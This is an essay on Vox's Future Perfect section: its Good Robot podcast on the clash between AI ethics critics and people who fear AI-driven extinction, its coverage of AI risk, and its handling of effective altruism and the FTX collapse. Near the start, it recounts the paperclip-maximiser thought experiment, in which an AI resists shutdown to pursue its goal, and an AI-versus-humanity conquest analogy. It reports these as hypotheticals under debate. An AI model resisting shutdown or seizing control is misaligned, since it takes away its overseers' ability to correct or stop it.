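AI ethics critics study harms that AI already causes, such as bias, labour abuse and concentrated power, and think that talk of extinction distracts from these harms. Good Robot is Future Perfect's fullest treatment of their dispute with people who fear an apocalypse. Its host, Julia Longoria, had recently started working with Vox and presented herself as a "normie" who had been avoiding the subject.

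Longoria began with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI, told to make paperclips, turns the whole galaxy into them. Because making paperclips is its only goal, it resists anyone who tries to switch it off, even though it does not hate people. Longoria went to a rationalist conference to ask how this might happen in practice. Whenever she pressed people for something concrete, they gave her another thought experiment. One compared a conflict between AI and humans to a 21st-century army fighting an 11th-century one.

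Piper explained Yudkowsky's case better, reducing it to two claims: people will probably build an AI smarter than themselves, perhaps soon, and doing so safely is extremely difficult. Musk and Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI, accepted that such an AI was possible and set out to build it. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with inspiring the company, but Yudkowsky told Longoria, "I did not get the thing I wanted," and thinks it is heading for catastrophe.

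Longoria and Gebru agree that fear of superintelligence helped create the companies now racing to build it. Gebru blames the movement and its donors, while Longoria blames the companies' founders for accepting half of a warning and ignoring the rest.

Longoria was hard to persuade. She thought talk of superintelligence had "religious vibes", reported a racist remark for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had apologised, and said that a hypothetical apocalypse did not keep her up at night. She worried more about what OpenAI might be doing with recordings of her voice. The episode closes with researchers who find Yudkowsky's ideas meaningless and object that such thought experiments take up money and attention.

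The next episode, the longest of the four at 49 minutes, featured those researchers. Its guests included Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in facial recognition, and Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-author on the paper that preceded their departures from Google, according to the podcast directory Rephonic. The third episode covered effective altruism and Singer's drowning child parable, his argument that failing to help distant strangers is like walking past a child drowning in a pond. In the last episode, Longoria asked what people could do about AI. The guests included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth group Encode Justice.

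The series is strong evidence that Future Perfect was not shutting out AI ethics critics by 2025, though it doesn't show how the section treated them during its first six years. A writer on a small team who spends a week on extinction can't spend it on facial recognition, but Vox had other reporters who could cover the harms of technology. Some people see the opposite imbalance in the press as a whole. A writer for Pirate Wires, a technology publication, complained that Gebru had come to dominate most media coverage of AI safety and that journalists loved no AI ethicist more.

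We can learn little from Good Robot's reception about whether it persuaded either camp. TED ran the first episode on one of its podcasts and interviewed Longoria on another. In that interview, *AI, “normies,” and ethical consumption algorithms with Julia Longoria* (2025), she talked about the divide among AI researchers and the "pilfering" of authors' and journalists' work. Rephonic gives the Future Perfect podcast 4.5 stars out of 5, but that score covers every season, and the reviews Rephonic displays are four or five years old.

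### Whether readers were misled

Piper's boldest statement in 2018 was that many AI researchers thought careless use of advanced AI could end all life. Later evidence supports her. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, at 10 per cent or more. The researchers may be wrong about the risk, but Piper accurately reported that serious people in the field were worried.

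Another objection is that such coverage leaves the danger vague. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, analysed risk as the product of a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. Talk of extinction makes the exposure enormous, since it includes everyone who might live before the sun burns out, but the hazard is just "AI", a term Benthall considers far too imprecise for so grave a claim. He thinks more mundane losses are far more likely. Longoria felt much the same frustration at the conference and let her listeners hear it.

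Sigal Samuel went further in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025), an article about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at 99.5 per cent, and Soares put it above 95 per cent. Samuel found many of their arguments "alarmingly compelling", but she felt the same about the rival view that AI is a normal technology to which society can adapt. She compared switching between the two views to looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. She concluded that each was a whole worldview, with assumptions and values that a reader might not notice, and asked whether people needed a different story altogether.

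Piper, who had left Vox by then, did not fully accept the book's case either. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she wrote that she agreed with about half of it and had been arguing with Yudkowsky about the other half for years. She listed three premises that he and Soares defend at length: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost certainly want something that led it to do so, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. She wrote that the argument also needs two unstated premises, which the book barely defends.

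By Weiss-Blatt's standard, this later work does well at saying who is giving the warnings and what ideas lie behind them, but less well at saying who pays for the coverage. In the first episode of Good Robot, Longoria told listeners about Vox Media's deal with OpenAI and admitted she wasn't sure what it meant. She also quoted the head of Anthropic, but did not mention on air the Anthropic investor whose foundation had helped to fund Future Perfect. That omission matters in a series about who shaped the debate over AI, but it is far from enough to show that Future Perfect misled people about the danger. Nobody seems to have surveyed its readers about what they came to believe.

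### What the laboratories' own alarm proves

Defenders of the section can reply that the subject deserved early coverage, and events in 2026 helped their case. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts what followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and governments to cooperate in pacing development, and the heads of OpenAI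 and Google DeepMind backed him.

A subject is hard to call fringe when the industry's own leaders talk about it this way. An editor who assigned it in 2018 spotted a story that most newsrooms reached about five years later, and that would be good news judgment even if the fears prove groundless.

Some critics who distrust the laboratories think the warnings are advertising. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, argued that OpenAI had no reason to fear scaring off customers, because it was selling "fearsome power". Benthall pointed out that talk of extinction had returned just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called such talk a story that the industry itself had imposed. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that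 the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

Marketing may explain some of what chief executives say, but it doesn't explain well why Coxon gave up his job to accuse two companies of recklessness, or why employees asked for their own work to go more slowly. People can also distrust the companies and still take the danger seriously. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* grants that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is one of them, and objects to leaving private companies in charge.

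A better reason for doubt is that the people warning of catastrophe may not have reached their views independently. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, describes Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organisation. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasted in 2024 that the site's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, those leaders agree with Piper partly because the writers who first convinced her also influenced them, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the same warning from people who had never read those writers.

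## Whether Future Perfect criticises effective altruism

In her 2019 talk, Piper promised effective altruists that Future Perfect would direct people to GiveWell for as long as its writers thought it was the best place to send them. But if GiveWell turned out to be "fraudulently buying yachts or something", they would report every sign of it in detail. She hoped the section could be "a voice for accountability" if the movement ever needed one. Minutes later she called the charity's staff "our friends at GiveWell", and it is harder for a reporter to expose a friend than a stranger.

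FTX collapsed in November 2022, with billions of dollars in customers' deposits apparently gone. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then the best-known effective altruist in business, and his family's foundation had awarded Future Perfect a grant that August.

### Before the collapse

The second season of Future Perfect's podcast, in 2019, was about how donors shape the movements they fund. Piper said they did so "for good and sometimes for ill".

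In August 2022 Matthews applied some of that thinking to effective altruism, in a long history of its growth from "a small clique of philosophy nerds" into a force with billions of dollars. He admitted finding it hard to write dispassionately about the movement because it had changed his life "overwhelmingly for the better". It had shown him a world beyond Senate committees and inspired him to co-found Future Perfect. He also feared that it could all "come crashing down", particularly when so much depended on a few enormous donors. That month he also called it "morally questionable" for FTX's advertising to use celebrities to draw ordinary people into cryptocurrency.

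Matthews identified the right danger three months early. But he wrote as a worried member of the movement, and although he was open about his bias, he still had it. Another newsroom might have assigned the article to someone whose life had not been changed by effective altruism.

Samuel also wrote before the collapse, but was more critical. In *Effective altruism's most controversial idea*, published on 6 September, Samuel (2022) compared longtermism to a railway line with three stations: the weaker version of the view, the stronger version, and a willingness to take big risks to make the future utopian. She was content to stop at the weaker version.

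One of Samuel's objections concerned expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or buy a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight trillion future people. The second option has an expected value of eight million lives, so a donor who maximised expected value would let the million die. MacAskill replied that he would not endorse longtermism if it relied on such tiny probabilities, and that the risks from AI and pandemics were much larger. Samuel accepted this, but pointed out that each such concession made strong longtermism look more like the weak kind. She also objected that it was unjust to divert money from people who were suffering now.

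Samuel also reported on a change to a paper by MacAskill and his Oxford colleague Hilary Greaves. In the 2019 version, they wrote that people evaluating actions could often ignore all the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years. They removed this from the 2021 version. MacAskill told Samuel that they had feared it would mislead the public, but she thought it accurately showed where their argument led.

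Samuel then turned to power, quoting Carla Cremer, an Oxford scholar. Cremer argued that a small, unrepresentative group should not control the study of risks to all humanity, and worried that critics would keep quiet for fear of losing grants and jobs. Samuel added that Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was giving out millions, and that MacAskill helped decide who got the money. Right after that, she disclosed Future Perfect's own grant from another of Bankman-Fried's foundations.

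This article is better evidence of the section's independence than anything else it published about effective altruism before the collapse. Within weeks of the award, one of the section's writers questioned both the ideas of the movement's most prominent philosopher and the donor's influence. She was gentler with the donor. She credited him with letting other people hand out more than $130 million of his money, and she did not ask how he had made it.

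In October 2022 MIT Technology Review published harsher criticism, describing the Future Fund and similar projects as focused on "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, quotes a warning that an ethical or legal scandal around Bankman-Fried would "inevitably" damage the movement. The warning was evidently written before any such scandal had broken.

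### Piper's messages with Bankman-Fried

Piper wrote to Bankman-Fried on Twitter on 13 November, after the news broke. She had interviewed him for a profile earlier that year but did not expect an answer, because two federal agencies were investigating him. He answered at length, and Vox published the exchange on 16 November as *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself*. Piper asked whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. "Yeah," he replied, adding that this was not all of it, "but it's a lot". He also expressed contempt for regulators.

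Bankman-Fried complained that evening that he had been venting and thought he was talking "to a friend of mine", according to CoinMarketCap's *Sam Bankman-Fried Trashes Regulators, Ethics and the Last Shreds of His Reputation*. In her defence, Piper told fellow effective altruists that she had explained how speaking on and off the record worked during their May interview, and that he had been impatient because he already knew. Before publishing, she had emailed him, signing as a Vox Media reporter, to say she was writing about what he had told her and to check that the Twitter account was his.

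Her defence is convincing. Journalists normally treat a conversation as on the record unless both sides have agreed otherwise, and Bankman-Fried had given a great many interviews. If he expected sympathy from Future Perfect, he misjudged it badly, and EA Forum commenters under *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* argued over why he might have expected it. One thought he had "carefully handpicked" a friendly journalist for a publicity exercise. Another agreed that he had probably chosen Piper for that reason, but thought she plainly did not believe him. A third objected that she had sent three thumbs up when he blamed a hacker for hundreds of millions of dollars leaving FTX after it filed for bankruptcy, and guessed that she was being friendly to keep him talking.

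Philosophers disagreed about what Bankman-Fried had admitted in his messages to Piper. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) first presented the exchange as an admission that effective altruism had been a front. Eden Lin replied in the comments that Piper had just reminded Bankman-Fried of an earlier conversation, in which he had said that people should not do unethical things for the greater good. Lin took that earlier statement to be the insincere part, and thought Bankman-Fried may have been a true believer who thought that good ends justified breaking ordinary moral rules. Torres, a fierce critic of the movement, agreed. Joseph Rachiele thought Bankman-Fried had taken back only the narrower claim that running a harmful business makes it harder to find partners for philanthropy. He faulted Piper for introducing the messages as though Bankman-Fried had disowned his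 ethical views in general.

The choice between these readings affects how much the interview hurt the movement. If Bankman-Fried was faking, effective altruists were among his victims. MacAskill said something similar that week, that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned" the movement's principles. If Bankman-Fried was sincere, the movement's ideas may have helped to cause the disaster. Many readers drew a third conclusion. The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* reported that people immediately took his remarks as confirmation that effective altruism was "a sham". Piper's target was Bankman-Fried, but the movement's reputation suffered too. Vox published the piece five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, when no one could have known how the damage would spread.

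### Blaming the movement

On the day the messages appeared, Vox also published an article by Samuel headlined "Effective altruism gave rise to Sam Bankman-Fried. Now it's facing a moral reckoning". She began the story with a lunch where MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried, then a student who wanted to work on animal welfare, that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away. Her account made both MacAskill, the closest thing the movement had to a leader, and a signature piece of its career advice part of the explanation.

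Matthews took nearly four weeks longer. He said he was too angry and depressed to write, "much to the impatience of my editor", who was not an effective altruist. In Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), Matthews said he lay awake thinking about how much of himself he saw in Bankman-Fried. He called the movement "deeply immature and myopic" and said it had enabled the people who ran FTX.

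Matthews put much of the blame on philosophers. Academic philosophy rewards people for following an argument to a strange conclusion, a habit that is dangerous in a company, however useful it is in a seminar. His main example was Bankman-Fried's interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Bankman-Fried said he would repeatedly accept a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so someone who cares only about expected value never stops. But the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 840. Matthews thought Bankman-Fried might have run his companies this way. He cited an unconfirmed account of a staff meeting in which the head of Alameda, Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, described choosing to use FTX customers' money instead of letting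 the fund default.

Cowen had published that interview in March 2022. Anyone covering Bankman-Fried that summer, at Vox or elsewhere, could have treated it as a warning.

Matthews also criticised Bankman-Fried's philanthropy for not separating the donor from the giving. To show how amateurish the operation was, he said that people from Bankman-Fried's charitable and political networks had sometimes emailed him pitches and copied in Bankman-Fried, whom he had never met. The emails also show that a future funder's circle had easy access to Future Perfect's lead writer, although publicists pitch to journalists every day.

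The article leaves much of effective altruism uncriticised. Matthews defended longtermist spending in practice, since most of it went to preventing pandemics and other specific threats. He also defended taking billionaires' money, arguing that causes without corporate backing seldom find another source. He praised GiveWell, crediting its recommendations with saving some 159,000 lives since 2009, and noted that he had given tens of thousands of dollars to its top charities. He called Open Philanthropy, the funder he would join three years later, a "much more normal organization" that the rest of the movement should copy. The contrast with Bankman-Fried's chaotic foundations was fair, and although a suspicious reader could connect the praise with the job, the three-year gap makes a link less likely.

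In the same article he answered the charge that Future Perfect belonged to the movement. He wrote that Vox had always called the section "inspired by" effective altruism, meaning that it used the movement's philosophy without being part of the movement, and that most of its staff were not effective altruists. The disaster therefore affected a newsroom that included both effective altruists and others, and the person most loyal to the movement wrote the most personal of the articles.

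Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives when FTX collapsed. Samuel interviewed him while guest-hosting the Vox podcast The Gray Area, in an episode called *Can effective altruism be redeemed?*. They discussed how the movement gives money away, how much it owes to utilitarianism, and what it should reform. The episode's notes disclosed the grant and directed listeners to Cremer's proposals for restructuring the movement. *How to reform effective altruism after Sam Bankman-Fried* (Samuel, 2023) also presented Karnofsky's thoughts on the movement's future. Samuel was questioning one of the most powerful people in the movement about its ideas and institutions. But a long interview about reform also gave him room to make his case, and both titles imply that the movement is worth saving.

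Cremer made the most far-reaching criticism of the movement's institutions. In January 2023 Vox published her article *How effective altruists ignored risk*. In it she recalled saying, six months before the collapse, that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She wanted the movement to become humbler and less centralised. Vox had now published a criticism of who held power in the movement, which would have applied even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

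### Complaints from effective altruists

Some effective altruists disliked Future Perfect for other reasons. When it was new, a post on the movement's forum argued that it often contained flawed journalism. One commenter said that Vox as a whole had knowingly published biased work for years because it brought in revenue and served political goals. He argued that Vox would not do the same in Future Perfect if it cared much about the movement, so it deserved no benefit of the doubt.

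Other commenters were warmer. One thought that Vox's writers respected the movement and were not trying to discredit figures such as MacAskill and Singer, so effective altruists should "treat them like ingroup members" and could withdraw their trust later. Another took the hiring of Piper as a sign of good faith because, as far as he knew, she had no experience in journalism, and Vox could more easily have hired someone who did. He believed that Future Perfect had produced more good journalism on the movement's causes in a few months than had perhaps existed before. A third, who also liked the section, described it as "kind of just publishing articles about effective altruism".

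The effective altruists commenting on Vox debated whether to trust it, which they would hardly have needed to do if they felt they controlled it. They discussed Vox as an ally whose loyalty was uncertain and whose mistakes might embarrass them. That suggests some distance, though less than most reporters would want from people they cover. None of these commenters asked Future Perfect to be tougher on effective altruism.

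### How much the criticism proves

The articles from 2022 and 2023 are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the charge that Future Perfect is a house organ for effective altruism. An organisation that controlled Future Perfect would not have chosen to publish Cremer, or to state in a headline that effective altruism "gave rise to" an accused fraudster.

A looser version is easier to reconcile with them, because effective altruists admire self-criticism. Karnofsky himself had warned in September 2022 that trying to maximise the good was perilous when nobody could reliably define or measure it, and Matthews quoted him in support. The movement therefore reacted mildly to Matthews. In *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, posted on the EA Forum the same day, Chappell (2022) called some of the criticisms "importantly correct", including the passage about immaturity,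 though he thought Matthews had then gone in the wrong direction. A movement's own magazine could publish an essay that its readers received this mildly.

The timing of the criticism weakens the evidence further. After 11 November 2022, serious publications were asking what effective altruism had to do with FTX, and silence would have harmed Future Perfect more than criticism did. Samuel's September article is stronger evidence because she wrote it before the scandal, when the donor whose influence she questioned was still rich. She continued in the same direction with a 2025 article on the worldview of the "AI doomers" and, in January 2026, questions to Anthropic's Askell about power. A 2025 episode of Good Robot was also about effective altruism. All of this is mainly criticism of ideas, or of a company close to the movement.

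Piper's promise, however, was about finding and reporting wrongdoing by institutions. The strongest evidence of independence would be a Future Perfect investigation that damaged a major EA organisation by exposing a problem no one else had exposed. None of the articles on FTX or longtermism did this. Time came closer in 2023, when it reported seven women's accounts of sexual misconduct in the movement. The women accused men, typically in the Bay Area, of using their power to groom younger women.

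A small team might avoid investigations because they are slow and expensive, not only out of loyalty. Piper said in 2019 that with more than three writers the section could take on stories that needed longer or on-the-ground reporting. Vox also wanted every article to make sense to a newcomer, which discourages investigating the internal affairs of organisations that few readers have heard of. Both explanations are weaker for Bankman-Fried, because by August 2022 Future Perfect had nine people, he was famous, and Matthews had already written on Vox that the industry behind his fortune was a kind of scam.
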